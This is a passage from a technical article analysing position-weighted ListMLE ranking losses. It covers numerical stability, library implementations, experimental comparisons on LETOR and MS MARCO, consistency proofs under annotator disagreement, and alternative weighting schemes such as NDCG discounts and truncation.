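The gains are consistent but small. Plain ListMLE was the weakest of the older methods on MQ2008-list, although it had beaten the other two on OHSUMED in tests by Xia and colleagues. On MQ2008-list, p-ListMLE's gain over ListNet was less than half its gain over ListMLE.

Lan and colleagues call the improvements significant, but they report no significance test, error bars or number of runs. Differences this small could be due to chance. They also tested only one set of weights, so the results don't show whether a gentler or steeper schedule would have done better. Their conclusion leaves the choice of weights to future work.

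They also don't say which gain function they used in the evaluation. With $2^r-1$ and ratings of up to about 700, the best document alone would account for 65% of the attainable DCG@10, and swapping the top two would lower NDCG@10 by 0.12. Their charts cover only 0.92 to 0.955. With the exponential gain, scores that high would mean that every method nearly always put the best document first, which seems unlikely. A gain equal to the rating would explain the scores more easily. In that case, the best and tenth-best documents had almost the same gain, and only the discount gave more weight to the top of the ranking.

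The weights also become very large in long lists. For a list of 700 items, the top weight is $2^{699}-1$, or about $2.6 \times 10^{210}$. The largest number in single precision, the usual 32-bit format, is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, so the weights overflow in any list of more than 128 items. Double precision can handle lists of up to 1,024 items, but some queries in MQ2008-list may well have more. The learning rates were all at least 0.00001, which is far too large to offset weights of this size. Lan and colleagues must have rescaled the weights, but they don't describe how.

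The relative weights fall steeply with position, whatever their scale. Position 1 has half the total, the first three positions have 87.5%, and the first ten have 99.9%. The order of the other 690 documents in a typical MQ2007-list query therefore has practically no effect on training, although those documents still count as losing candidates in the first ten stages. Plain ListMLE gave every position the same coefficient, yet its NDCG@10 was within 1% of p-ListMLE's. On these datasets, training on the order of the lower positions seems to have done little harm to the ranking at the top.

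### Computing the loss

Computing the loss requires the log of a sum over the remaining items at every stage. Calculating each sum separately for a list of 1,000 items would take almost 500,000 additions. Keeping a running total from the bottom of the target ranking takes far fewer. For the Moon responses, with exp(score) at 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the running totals are 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31. Each total after the first takes one addition, so a list of 1,000 takes only 999. Multiplying each stage's term by its weight adds almost no computation, so p-ListMLE takes about as much computation as ListMLE.

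Exponentials need some care. In single precision, exp(score) overflows when the score passes about 88. Programs can avoid this by first subtracting the largest score from all the others, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. *model utils*, a file of Python ranking code, does so and then takes a reversed cumulative sum and its logarithm. A problem remains at the other end of the scale, where the exponential of a score more than about 103 below the largest rounds to zero. If a stage has only such items left, its logarithm is undefined. Keeping the running total as a logarithm solves this:

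$$\ell_n = s_{(n)}, \qquad \ell_i = \log\big(\exp(s_{(i)}) + \exp(\ell_{i+1})\big)$$

At each step, the program factors out the larger of the two exponentials, which prevents overflow and makes rounding to zero harmless. Stage $i$'s term is then $\alpha(i)(\ell_i - s_{(i)})$.

Programs usually process lists in batches and pad the shorter ones with dummy items. The code in *model utils* gives the dummies a score of minus infinity, so their exponentials are zero and they drop out of every sum. Padding can still change the position weights. If the program takes $n$ to be the padded length, a list of five items padded to ten gets weights of 511, 255, 127, 63 and 31 instead of 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0. A list's weights would then depend on which other lists were in its batch.

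Libraries differ in how much they decide for the user:

- Sentence Transformers' *Losses* describes a ready-made version, PListMLELoss, for models that score a query and a document together. The default weights are those of Lan and colleagues, with $n$ as the number of documents. Users can supply another function, and the example in the documentation is NDCG's discount up to a constant factor. The documentation contradicts itself about the default, since the code signature turns the weights on and the text says that the default is none. It recommends PListMLELoss over plain ListMLE, but says that another loss, LambdaLoss, generally does better than both.
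- TensorFlow's *tfr.keras.losses.ListMLELambdaWeight* lets the user pass in a function of the position. The weights are an optional addition to the library's ListMLE loss, and TensorFlow breaks ties in the ratings at random.
- Keras' *ListMLELoss* has a temperature setting but no position weights. LakshmiKalaKadali, in *Add Lambda Weights for PairWiseLoss and ListMLELoss*, proposed code for logarithmic weights. A reviewer objected that nothing connected it to the existing loss, so no program would ever run it.

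### Large weights and the learning rate

The ratios between the weights determine which stages get priority, but the absolute size of the weights also affects training. In stochastic gradient descent, multiplying all the weights by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 10, because each update is the gradient times the learning rate. With equal scores and a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the Moon responses raises A's score by 0.08 under plain ListMLE and by 1.2 under p-ListMLE with weights of 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0. If p-ListMLE does better or worse than plain ListMLE, the cause may therefore be the larger step and not the new priorities. Lan and colleagues reduced this problem by selecting the learning rate from several values.

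A single learning rate can't correct the imbalance between lists of different lengths. The unnormalised weights sum to $2^n - n - 1$, which is 26 for five items and 1,013 for ten. A ten-item list therefore has 39 times the total weight of a five-item list, compared with 2.25 times under plain ListMLE. For long lists, each extra document roughly doubles the total. A query with 720 documents would have about a million times the weight of one with 700, so a few of the longest lists would determine nearly everything the model learned. Dividing the weights by their sum gives every list the same total.

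Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, hides part of this effect. It divides each gradient by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a constant factor in the loss largely cancels out. Many training programs also clip the gradient, shrinking it whenever its overall size exceeds a limit. Neither method restores the balance between long and short lists within a batch, because both act on the gradient summed over the whole batch.

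Training runs published by tomaarsen, who works at the AI company Hugging Face, allow a direct comparison of ListMLE with and without position weights. *CrossEncoder based on microsoft/MiniLM-L12-H384-uncased* describes a small language model trained with plain ListMLE on 78,704 search queries from the MS MARCO dataset, each with up to ten passages. tomaarsen also trained three versions with position weights, using the same learning rate, a variant of Adam and a clipping limit of 1. Each model re-ranked 100 candidates per query on three small search benchmarks.

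| Position weights | Loss at the first step | Mean NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (plain ListMLE) | 15.04 | 0.390 |
| Decreasing, unnormalised | 1,412.31 | 0.528 |
| Decreasing, summing to 1 | 2.19 | 0.524 |
| Decreasing, softmax | 2.29 | 0.539 |

The model names and starting losses indicate how each run scaled its weights. For ten equally scored passages, the default weights divided by their sum give a loss of 2.19, which matches the starting loss of the run that tomaarsen labelled "sum-to-1". The starting loss of tomaarsen's first weighted run was more than 600 times larger, which is consistent with unnormalised weights. The two runs' final results are still almost the same, probably because of Adam, clipping and the maximum of ten passages per list.

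Decreasing weights improve NDCG@10 by about 0.13 to 0.15 over equal weights, far more than in the LETOR tests. The candidates' original order scores 0.455, so the model trained with plain ListMLE made the results worse, while all three weighted versions improved them.

Ties are the most likely reason. In most of the examples shown, one passage has the label 1 and all the others have 0, so the labels don't determine the order after position 1. The runs took the passages in the order given, and ListMLE treated that order as correct. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) warns that training a model to choose one document from several with the same rating can confuse it. With one relevant passage out of ten, the labels determine the correct choice only at stage 1. When all scores are equal, that stage supplies 13% of the gradient under plain ListMLE and 51% under the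 default weights. In tomaarsen's softmax run, the starting loss is close to log 10, or 2.30, the loss of stage 1 alone for ten passages, so nearly all the weight was probably on that stage.

On this reading, the weights helped mostly by suppressing stages that had no right answer. A loss that handled ties properly might have achieved much the same gain without position weights. On the LETOR lists, which had a complete order, the gain was below 1%.

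The comparison has other weaknesses. Each version was trained only once, and the saved checkpoint was the one that scored highest on the same benchmarks used for the final results. The softmax version scored 0.539 at one checkpoint and 0.500 at the next, so its lead over the other two weighted versions is weak evidence that softmax weighting is better. Plain ListMLE also learned more slowly, reaching only 0.107 after 1,500 steps, compared with about 0.5 for the weighted versions. Training stopped after one pass through the data, and plain ListMLE might have closed part of the gap with more steps or a higher learning rate.

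## When position weights change the answer, and what the consistency proofs show

Position weights changed the results very little on the LETOR lists and a great deal on MS MARCO. With unlimited data, they can change what a model learns only if no single set of scores is best for every stage. This can happen when annotators disagree or when the scorer is too simple for the data.

### When the Plackett-Luce model is correct

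Suppose a large crowd ranks the five Moon responses exactly as the Plackett-Luce model describes, with true exp(score) values of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. At stage 1, 16 people in 31 choose A, 8 in 31 choose B, and so on. The average of stage 1's loss term over the crowd is lowest when the model's choice probabilities equal these frequencies, and the true scores make them equal. The true scores also match the frequencies at every later stage, whichever responses people have already chosen. For example, among the people who put A first, 8 in 15 put B next. The true scores therefore minimise every stage's term at once, so they also minimise any sum of the terms with positive weights. With unlimited data, any positive position weights lead to the same scores.

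With limited data, position weights make the estimates less precise if the model is correct. Maximum likelihood weights every stage equally and, in large samples, gives the most precise scores possible. Unequal weights rely on fewer of the choices, so the scores vary more from sample to sample. For five equally strong items, the weights 15, 7, 3 and 1 raise the variance by 55%, so p-ListMLE needs about 1.55 times as many rankings as plain ListMLE for the same precision. Training on stage 1 alone takes 3.4 times as many. Longer lists increase the number of extra rankings needed. For 100 equally strong items, weights that halve at each position need about 32 times as many rankings as plain ListMLE, because nearly all the weight falls on the first few of the 99 choices.

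The argument works only for weights that are fixed before the choice is made, such as those that depend on position, the length of the list or the items already placed. It fails if the weight depends on which item wins. Suppose training triples a stage's weight whenever someone chooses B. B's wins then count as if they were three times as frequent, and the best-fitting exp(score) for B becomes 24 instead of 8, ahead of A's 16. In general, the learned score is the true score plus the logarithm of the item's weight, and more data does not remove the error. Weighting each stage by the gain of the chosen document, to bring NDCG into the loss, would distort the scores in this way.

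### When annotators disagree

For three new responses, again called A, B and C, 60% of annotators give the ranking A, B, C and 40% give B, C, A. No set of Plackett-Luce scores can reproduce this split, because finite scores give all six orders some probability and only two occur. Different scores now minimise the loss at each stage, so the scores that minimise the total loss depend on the weights. The next table gives the strengths (exp(score), scaled to sum to 1) that minimise the expected loss when stage 1 has a weight of 1.

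| Weight of stage 2 | A | B | C | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain ListMLE) | 0.324 | 0.530 | 0.146 | B, A, C |
| 0.631 (NDCG's discount) | 0.405 | 0.476 | 0.119 | B, A, C |
| 0.458 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 | A and B tie |
| 0.333 (p-ListMLE's tested weights) | 0.486 | 0.432 | 0.082 | A, B, C |
| 0 (stage 1 only) | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 | A, B, C |

Stage 1 alone favours A 60–40. Stage 2 favours B, because the first group chooses B over C and the second group chooses C over A. Plain ListMLE weights both stages equally, and A's loss to C lowers its score enough to put B first. A overtakes B when the stage 2 weight falls below 11/24 of the stage 1 weight. The weighting that Lan and colleagues tested gives weights of 3 and 1 for three items, a ratio of 1/3, so p-ListMLE puts A first. NDCG's discount, used as a position weight, would not be steep enough to put A first.

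Plain ListMLE ranks the items B, A, C here, even though no annotator gave that order and 60% of them prefer A to B. This conflict with the majority could not happen if the rankings came from a Plackett-Luce model. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes that under that model, a majority always prefers the stronger of two items.

Extra weight on the top does not necessarily improve the ranking under NDCG, because the better order depends on the gains. Suppose each annotator's first, second and third choices have ratings of 2, 1 and 0, and the gain equals the rating. A's average gain is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and B's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Putting B first gives an expected NDCG of 0.896, against 0.868 for A, B, C. With the usual exponential gains of 3, 1 and 0, both averages are 1.8 and the two orders tie. A is the better choice for first place only when the top gain is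 more than three times the second. If the favourites had a rating of 3 instead of 2, the top gain would be 7, and A's average gain would be 4.2, against 3.4 for B.

*Learning Scoring Functions with Order-Preserving Losses and Standardized Supervision* (Buffoni, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2011) sets out the result that sorting items by average gain gives the best expected DCG at any cut-off. The same holds for NDCG if each gain is divided by the best DCG attainable for that set of ratings before averaging. The steepness of the discount doesn't affect the best order, as long as the discount factor falls down the list. So for a scorer that can produce any order, NDCG's emphasis on the top positions is no reason to give the early stages more weight. The best order depends on the gains, which neither plain ListMLE nor a fixed set of position weights takes into account.

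A different goal can favour A. If a system shows one response and succeeds only when the user sees their favourite, A succeeds 60% of the time and B 40%. Stage 1 alone is the right loss for that goal. Choosing the weights therefore partly means deciding whose disappointment counts, since 40% of the annotators rank A last and none rank B last.

Language models are often trained on preferences from mixed groups of annotators. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* warns that this is likely to make the Plackett-Luce model misestimate preferences on polarising topics. One remedy is to fit a separate Plackett-Luce model to each group, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *MoPLEx* without knowing in advance who belongs to which group. On two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and PERSONA, their ranking accuracy was 15.2% higher on average than that of the baselines,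 one of which was a single Plackett-Luce model. With $k$ groups, two different sets of groups can fit rankings of $2k-1$ items or fewer equally well, so the method needs lists of at least $2k$ items, or four items for two groups. When it works, it recovers both opinions in the example, whereas position weights can only determine which one wins.

A scorer that is too simple creates a similar conflict, even if every annotator agrees. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve. The line has to miss some of the points, and the weights determine which. The two scorers in the earlier example were an extreme case, since neither could order all five documents correctly. NDCG's discount does matter here, because when the scorer can't sort every list by average gain, errors are better placed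 where few readers look, and weights that favour the top can move them there.

### Consistency with exact order and with the top k

The theoretical case for p-ListMLE rests on consistency. A loss is consistent with a target measure if minimising the loss with unlimited data also gives the best value of the measure. The scorer in the proofs can assign any scores, so the proofs deal with noise and disagreement in the rankings, not with a scorer that is too simple.

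Xia and colleagues proved the first of these results in their paper on ListMLE. It concerns the all-or-nothing 0–1 loss on whole permutations, which ListMLE replaces. The best prediction under this loss is the most common ranking, and ListMLE finds it if the data meet a condition called order preservation. For two items, the condition holds if every ranking that puts the better item ahead is more probable than the same ranking with those two items exchanged. The data must meet this condition for each pair of items that are adjacent in the correct order.

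Plackett-Luce data satisfy the condition whenever the items differ in strength, but the 60–40 example does not. B, C, A has a probability of 0.4, while the same ranking with A and B swapped has a probability of 0, which favours B over A. Comparing A, B, C with B, A, C favours A over B instead. Predicting the most common ranking, A, B, C, would be exactly right for 60% of the annotators, but plain ListMLE predicts B, A, C, which is right for none of them. Without order preservation, ListMLE can therefore fail even at the target its inventors chose for it.

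When the condition holds, however, ListMLE achieves more than the theorem states. In each pair of twin rankings, the more probable one puts the better item higher and so gives it the larger gain. Across all pairs, the better item therefore has the higher average gain under any gain function that decreases down the ranking. So plain ListMLE, without position weights, finds the order that both minimises whole-permutation error and maximises expected NDCG.

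An exact match over hundreds of positions is an unrealistic target for a search engine. Xia, Liu and Li (2009), in *Statistical Consistency of Top-k Ranking*, therefore studied top-k error, which counts a prediction as right if the first $k$ positions match. They showed that ListMLE truncated after $k$ stages is consistent with this target under a weaker condition on only the top $k$ positions. As $k$ gets smaller, the condition on the data becomes easier to meet, but fewer losses are consistent. A loss that is consistent with whole-permutation error may therefore miss the best item for position 1.

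They illustrate this with a family of three-item cases. In one, 40% of annotators rank the items A, B, C, 30% rank them B, A, C, and 30% rank them C, B, A. A is the most common favourite, and stage 1 alone puts it first. Plain ListMLE gives A, B and C strengths of 0.36, 0.51 and 0.13, so it puts B first. That is a mistake under top-1 error but the better answer under NDCG with gains of 3, 1 and 0. Unlike top-k error, NDCG gives credit for a good second choice, which brings B's average gain to 1.6, compared with 1.5 for A.

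Truncation clearly improved ListMLE on two of the three search datasets that Xia and colleagues tested, but made little difference on OHSUMED. They suggest that OHSUMED may satisfy the order-preservation condition for many values of $k$. Ties could also explain the difference, because the two datasets where truncation helped have only two rating levels. Most of the order that plain ListMLE learns from them is therefore arbitrary, and truncation discards much of it.

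### Consistency with NDCG

Consistency with NDCG is harder to achieve outside such favourable conditions. *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods* (Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang, 2011) characterised the losses that are consistent with NDCG and found that several common listwise losses are not. According to Lan and colleagues, ListNet and RankCosine are among the inconsistent ones. Ravikumar and colleagues also showed how to make such losses consistent, and the modified versions did better on real data.

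The result about average gains suggests a repair, which is to use a loss whose best scores rank items by their average gain in the training data. Squared error is the simplest example. If the model predicts each item's normalised gain, its best prediction is the average, and sorting by the average is optimal. Buffoni and colleagues proved that a class of losses has this property, including their own pairwise loss. *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* proposes a listwise loss that is consistent with NDCG in settings common in search. These losses take the gains as input, whereas ListMLE uses only the order.

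The practical value of consistency is less clear. Buffoni and colleagues compared their consistent pairwise loss with the standard one on a Yahoo dataset of 30,000 queries, using linear scorers. Their loss raised NDCG from 0.833 to 0.837, a significant improvement. But when they normalised the standard loss by query and weighted pairs by the difference in gain, two familiar adjustments that don't guarantee consistency, it reached 0.838. A normalised version of the consistent loss stayed at 0.837. Results on a smaller dataset were similar.

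### The theorem behind p-ListMLE

Results like this one led Lan, Guo and colleagues (2012) to question the theory. Earlier work had shown that popular pairwise methods were inconsistent even on data with little noise, yet the methods performed well. *Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space* proposes a new assumption about the data, under which the pairwise methods are consistent.

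The assumption is that the data are rank-differentiable. This means there is one correct order such that, for every pair of items in it, no ranking with the better item ahead is less probable than its twin, and at least one is more probable. The data may be noisy, but the noise must never favour the wrong item of a pair, whatever the positions of the other items. Order preservation uses the same comparison between twins, but rank-differentiability is weaker because it allows ties between them. It still excludes the 60–40 example, where some comparisons between twins favour A over B and others favour B over A.

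In 2014, Lan and colleagues used this assumption to prove that p-ListMLE is consistent with weighted pairwise disagreement. This measure adds up a penalty for every pair of items that the predicted ranking puts in the wrong order, with larger penalties for items further apart in the target ranking. ListMLE had been proven consistent only with whole-permutation error, which ignores position, so they concluded that p-ListMLE is better in theory.

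The conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem is also true of plain ListMLE. The proof is by contradiction. If the best scorer gave the worse of two items the higher score, exchanging the two scores would lower the expected loss. One part of this reduction is the difference between the weights of the two items' positions, multiplied by the gap between their scores. The other part comes from the stages after the first item's position, down to and including the second's, where the exchange changes the denominators. If all the weights are equal, the first part is zero, but the second still lowers the loss. The step that rules out equal scores also works with equal weights, so decreasing weights are sufficient for the theorem but not necessary.

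The theorem also doesn't favour one set of weights over another. The 2012 paper proves that, with rank-differentiable data, the same order is best for every permitted set of pair penalties, so a loss that finds this order is consistent with all of them. Many losses do, including p-ListMLE, plain ListMLE and the pairwise losses, which take no account of position. An assumption that makes nearly every reasonable loss consistent can't show which one is better. Lan and colleagues cautioned in 2012 that the distribution of real rankings is hard to know and concluded that earlier findings of inconsistency were not conclusive, and the same caution applies to proofs of consistency.

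In the last step of the argument, Lan and colleagues show that pairwise disagreement is equivalent to a version of NDCG, which they call sharp-NDCG, if the penalty for a pair is the difference between the two items' gains. The discount in sharp-NDCG at position $i$ of $n$ is $n-i$, which falls linearly to zero. Near the top of a long list, this discount is much flatter than the usual one, although they describe it as sharper. The next table compares the two for 100 items.

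| Position | Usual discount | Linear discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 63% | 99% |
| 10 | 29% | 91% |
| 50 | 18% | 51% |
| 100 | 15% | 0% |

The linear discount falls faster than the usual one only from about position 11 onwards, though in a list of three it does so from the start. Because it drops by the same amount at every position, swapping two neighbours lowers the score by the difference between their gains, wherever they are in the list. With the gains of the five Moon responses, swapping A and B lowers the score eight times as much as swapping D and E, compared with about 67 times as much under the usual NDCG. Sharp-NDCG's extra emphasis on the top of the list therefore comes only from the gains.

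Lan and colleagues relied on this connection when they set the LETOR weights equal to the gains, expecting p-ListMLE to match sharp-NDCG and, through it, NDCG. On rank-differentiable data, the weights don't need to equal the gains, because any decreasing weights give the same order. On other data, p-ListMLE can disagree with sharp-NDCG even when they are equal. If the split in the first example were 59–41 instead of 60–40, and the gains and position weights were both 3, 1 and 0, the average gain would be 1.77 for A and 1.82 for B, so B should come first under both NDCG and sharp-NDCG. But p-ListMLE would give A a strength of 0.474 and B 0.442, putting A first. This error lowers NDCG by only about 0.005, but even unlimited data would not correct it.

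### Loss weights in networks that fit their data

The examples so far assume that the same list can come with conflicting rankings, or that the scorer is too simple to learn the right order. Often neither assumption holds for large neural networks. They can fit every training example, so there are no conflicts left for the position weights to resolve.

Byrd and Lipton tested what happens to loss weights in that situation. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 photographs, weighting the two classes in ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most ratios. Networks with different weights agreed on individual test images about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point. The result held when Byrd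 and Lipton mislabelled 5% of the training images, because the network learned the wrong labels too.

Once a network classifies every example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making its scores larger, and the examples closest to the boundary between the classes come to dominate the loss. For linear models, theory shows that the boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides, so its position depends on where the examples are, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of the effect along these lines.

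At each stage of ListMLE, when the correct item leads its closest rival by a wide gap, the loss term shrinks roughly as the exponential of minus the gap. Raising the stage's weight from 1 to 15 therefore changes the term as much as narrowing the gap by log 15, or about 2.7. That matters when the gaps are around 3, but much less when they are around 30. If a network puts every training list in the right order, the effect of position weights should therefore fade as the gaps grow. This is an inference, since Byrd and Lipton weighted classes of examples, not stages within a list. The effect would fade more slowly with the steep weights used for long lists. If the weights halve at each position, the weights of the first and fiftieth stages differ by a factor equivalent to a gap of 34.

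The weights' influence can still fade when annotators disagree. If each prompt has a ranking from only one annotator, a large network can memorise each ranking, just as the image network memorised the wrong labels. But if the training data contain both rankings of the same three responses, no scorer can fit both, and the weights keep their influence however long training lasts.

The effect of the weights fades slowly, and most training stops well before it is gone. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. This usually takes three or four passes through the data, but with the most extreme weights the model's predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. tomaarsen's MS MARCO runs made a single pass, so the large effect of the position weights there fits this pattern. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports later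 findings that weights can still affect how well a model generalises when training stops after a finite number of steps.

In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect, presumably because it stops the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. With an L2 penalty, a weight's real strength depends on a setting that has nothing to do with ranking. Changing the loss is a more direct solution. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that weights keep their influence on a linear classifier that fits all its data if the loss falls off as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. In experiments, neural networks behaved similarly. Using such a loss for ranking would mean replacing the logarithm of the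 Plackett-Luce probability at each stage, and the loss would then no longer be a likelihood.

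## Other weights and cut-offs, compared position by position

Most training stops before the influence of position weights fades, so the choice of weights matters. p-ListMLE allows any decreasing sequence, but Lan and colleagues tested only one, in which the weight roughly halves at each position. Several alternatives change only the weight given to each Plackett-Luce stage.

### The NDCG discount as a weight

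An obvious candidate is NDCG's discount, $\alpha(i) = 1/\log_2(1+i)$, which gives five items weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. TensorFlow calls the function that sets the weights for its ListMLE loss a rank discount function.

This schedule favors the top of the list only mildly. In a list of 100, the first ten stages get 22% of the total weight, compared with 10% under plain ListMLE and 99.9% under the weights that Lan and colleagues tested. If all 100 scores are equal, training with the discount raises the scores of the top 52 items and lowers the rest. Plain ListMLE raises the top 63, and weights that halve at each position raise only the top six.

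The discount fixes the imbalance between the two ends of the list. With it, the gap between the top two of 100 items grows 2.5 times as fast as the gap between the bottom two, whereas under plain ListMLE it grows 99 times more slowly. A little further down the list, though, the discount barely changes from one position to the next, and the gap between positions 10 and 11 grows less than a tenth as fast as the bottom gap. Yet for the same difference in gain, swapping the items at positions 10 and 11 lowers NDCG about 31 times as much as swapping those at 99 and 100.

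The discount also accounts for only part of NDCG's emphasis on the top, and the gains supply the rest. In the example of Lan and colleagues, discount weights still give a lower loss to the scorer that swaps the top two documents (2.34) than to the one that reverses the bottom three (2.97).

### Weights from a bound on NDCG

In *Ranking Measures and Loss Functions in Learning to Rank* (2009), published five years before p-ListMLE, Chen, Liu, Lan and colleagues derived weights that contain both the gain and the discount. They wanted a loss that is never smaller than the NDCG error, $1-\text{NDCG}$, so that a low enough loss guarantees a high NDCG.

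They treat each stage as a classification task. Stage $i$ is wrong if any other item left in the pool outscores the correct one. If the stage is right, only the $i-1$ items that belong higher up can come ahead of the correct item. It therefore lands in position $i$ or better and loses none of its discount. If the stage is wrong, the item may land anywhere, but the most it can lose is its whole contribution to DCG, which is its gain $G(i)$ times the discount $D(i)$. Adding up these possible losses gives

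$$1-\text{NDCG} \le \frac{1}{\text{DCG}_{\max}} \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} G(i)\,D(i)\,e_i$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if stage $i$ is wrong and 0 otherwise.

The next step brings in ListMLE. At a wrong stage, some rival has a higher exp(score) than the correct item, so the correct item's probability is below one half and the stage's term in the loss, $t_i$, is above $\ln 2$. One can therefore replace $e_i$ with $t_i/\ln 2$:

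$$1-\text{NDCG} \le \frac{1}{\text{DCG}_{\max} \ln 2} \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} G(i)\,D(i)\,t_i$$

Plain ListMLE also gives a bound, but only after multiplying every stage by the largest weight in the sum. Keeping each stage's own weight makes the bound tighter, so Chen and colleagues propose $\alpha(i) = G(i)D(i)$. For the five Moon responses the weights are 15, 4.42, 1.5, 0.43 and 0. They add up to the best attainable DCG, 21.35, so dividing by $\text{DCG}_{\max}$ makes them sum to 1. Stage 1 gets 70% of the total, compared with 58% under the p-ListMLE weights of 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0.

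In the example with two scorers, these weights give the scorer with the higher NDCG a slightly lower loss (50.2 against 51.4), which the tested p-ListMLE weights did not do.

Another advantage is that items rated 0 have no gain, so the stages that sort irrelevant documents drop out. In an MS MARCO list with one relevant passage, only stage 1 is left.

The bound is a weak guarantee. When the Moon responses have exp(score) values of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, their order is perfect and the NDCG error is 0, but the weighted bound is 0.93. The unweighted bound is 2.29, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1. If A and B swap scores, the error is 0.138 and the weighted bound rises to 1.55.

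A tighter bound does not necessarily give better weights either. A misplaced item keeps at least the discount of the last position, so $G(i)(D(i)-D(n))$ would also work as the weight. That bound is tighter still, but its weights of 9.20, 1.71, 0.34 and 0.04 are so steep that, when all scores are equal, training lowers the second-best response's score. The method of Chen and colleagues gives every stage the same weight for mean average precision (MAP), an older measure that also rewards relevant documents near the top. The weights therefore depend on how the bound is proved as well as on what the measure rewards.

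Because the gain belongs to the item, the weight depends on which item is chosen at each stage, and this distorts the learned scores when judges disagree. The distortion can be useful. Suppose 60% of judges rate response A 1 and response B 0, while 40% rate B 4 and A 0. Plain ListMLE puts A first. The gain weights put B first, with an exp(score) ten times A's, which equals the ratio of their average gains (6 to 0.6). That order is better for DCG but worse for NDCG, which divides each list's DCG by its best attainable value and so makes the two groups' favourites equally valuable. The bound includes this division, but the training loss that Chen and colleagues give omits it.

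They tested the weights on OHSUMED, the benchmark of 106 queries:

| Method | NDCG@5 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| ListMLE | 0.447 | 0.435 |
| Weighted ListMLE | 0.459 | 0.445 |
| RankNet | 0.457 | 0.441 |
| Weighted RankNet | 0.487 | 0.460 |

Chen and colleagues derived similar weights for RankNet, a pairwise method. Weighting improved ListMLE by about 0.01, which brought it roughly level with unweighted RankNet. They call the improvements significant but report no test, and with so few queries a difference of 0.01 is weak evidence.

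### Truncation

Truncation gives the first $k$ stages a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0:

$$L_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[ \log \sum_{j=i}^{n} \exp(s_{(j)}) - s_{(i)} \Big]$$

The sum inside the logarithm still runs over the whole pool, so the items below position $k$ take part as losing candidates.

This loss is the exact negative log-likelihood of a partial ranking that orders only the top $k$ items. Summing the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all complete rankings that start with those $k$ items in that order leaves only the first $k$ factors, because the probabilities of all possible orders of the rest sum to 1. Truncation is therefore the natural choice when the data contain no order below position $k$.

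*LexLattice* (Rittikar and Ramanna, 2026) summarises European Union laws by selecting paragraphs. To build the target ranking, it starts with an empty summary and repeatedly adds the paragraph that most increases the overlap with a human-written summary, stopping when no paragraph increases it or after 40 paragraphs. The laws average 116 paragraphs, and the unselected ones have no order to learn. Because the Plackett-Luce model fixes only the differences between scores, *LexLattice* adds a small classification term, which gives the scores an absolute scale.

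Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *K-order Ranking Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, argue for truncation even when a full order exists. They train language models for product search and recommendation, where users look only at the top few results and feedback on the other items is imprecise. Because the number of relevant items varies, they set $k$ for each query to the number of candidates that the language model scores above a threshold. Training moves from small values of $k$ to larger ones. With $k=1$, only the first stage remains, and Cai and colleagues note that this is S-DPO, which contrasts one good item with several worse ones.

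Truncation weights the top $k$ positions equally, so, like plain ListMLE, it is slow at first to separate the items at the very top. Take 100 items with equal scores and $k=10$. The gradient pushes the best item's score up by 0.99 and the tenth's by 0.90. The gap between positions 10 and 11 grows 99 times as fast as the gap between positions 1 and 2. Training therefore mostly separates the top ten from the rest at first, and the order within the ten gets a larger share of the gradient only once the other items' scores have fallen behind.

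Below the cut, the loss contains no information about the order, and training can undo an order the model already has. The loss pushes each item's score down in proportion to its exp(score), so higher scores fall faster. If the Moon responses have exp(score) values of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 and the loss keeps only the first stage, the downward pushes on B, C, D and E are 0.26, 0.13, 0.06 and 0.03. These four are in the correct order, but training brings their scores closer together if the scores can move freely. A scorer with shared parameters may keep some of the order, since the features that identify the best item may also help to sort the others.

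### Five equal scores under each set of weights

The next table gives the derivative for each Moon response when all the scores are equal. A positive derivative means training lowers the score. The first row repeats the unweighted case. Two rows use weights that sum to 1, which makes all their derivatives smaller, so the last column divides the size of E's derivative by the size of A's so that the rows can be compared.

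| Weights | A | B | C | D | E | E ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (plain ListMLE) | −0.80 | −0.55 | −0.22 | +0.28 | +1.28 | 1.60 |
| NDCG discount | −0.80 | −0.27 | +0.02 | +0.31 | +0.74 | 0.92 |
| 15, 7, 3, 1, 0, divided by their sum | −0.46 | −0.09 | +0.11 | +0.20 | +0.24 | 0.52 |
| Gain × discount, divided by their sum | −0.56 | −0.01 | +0.15 | +0.21 | +0.23 | 0.40 |
| First two stages | −0.80 | −0.55 | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.45 | 0.56 |
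| First stage only | −0.80 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.25 |

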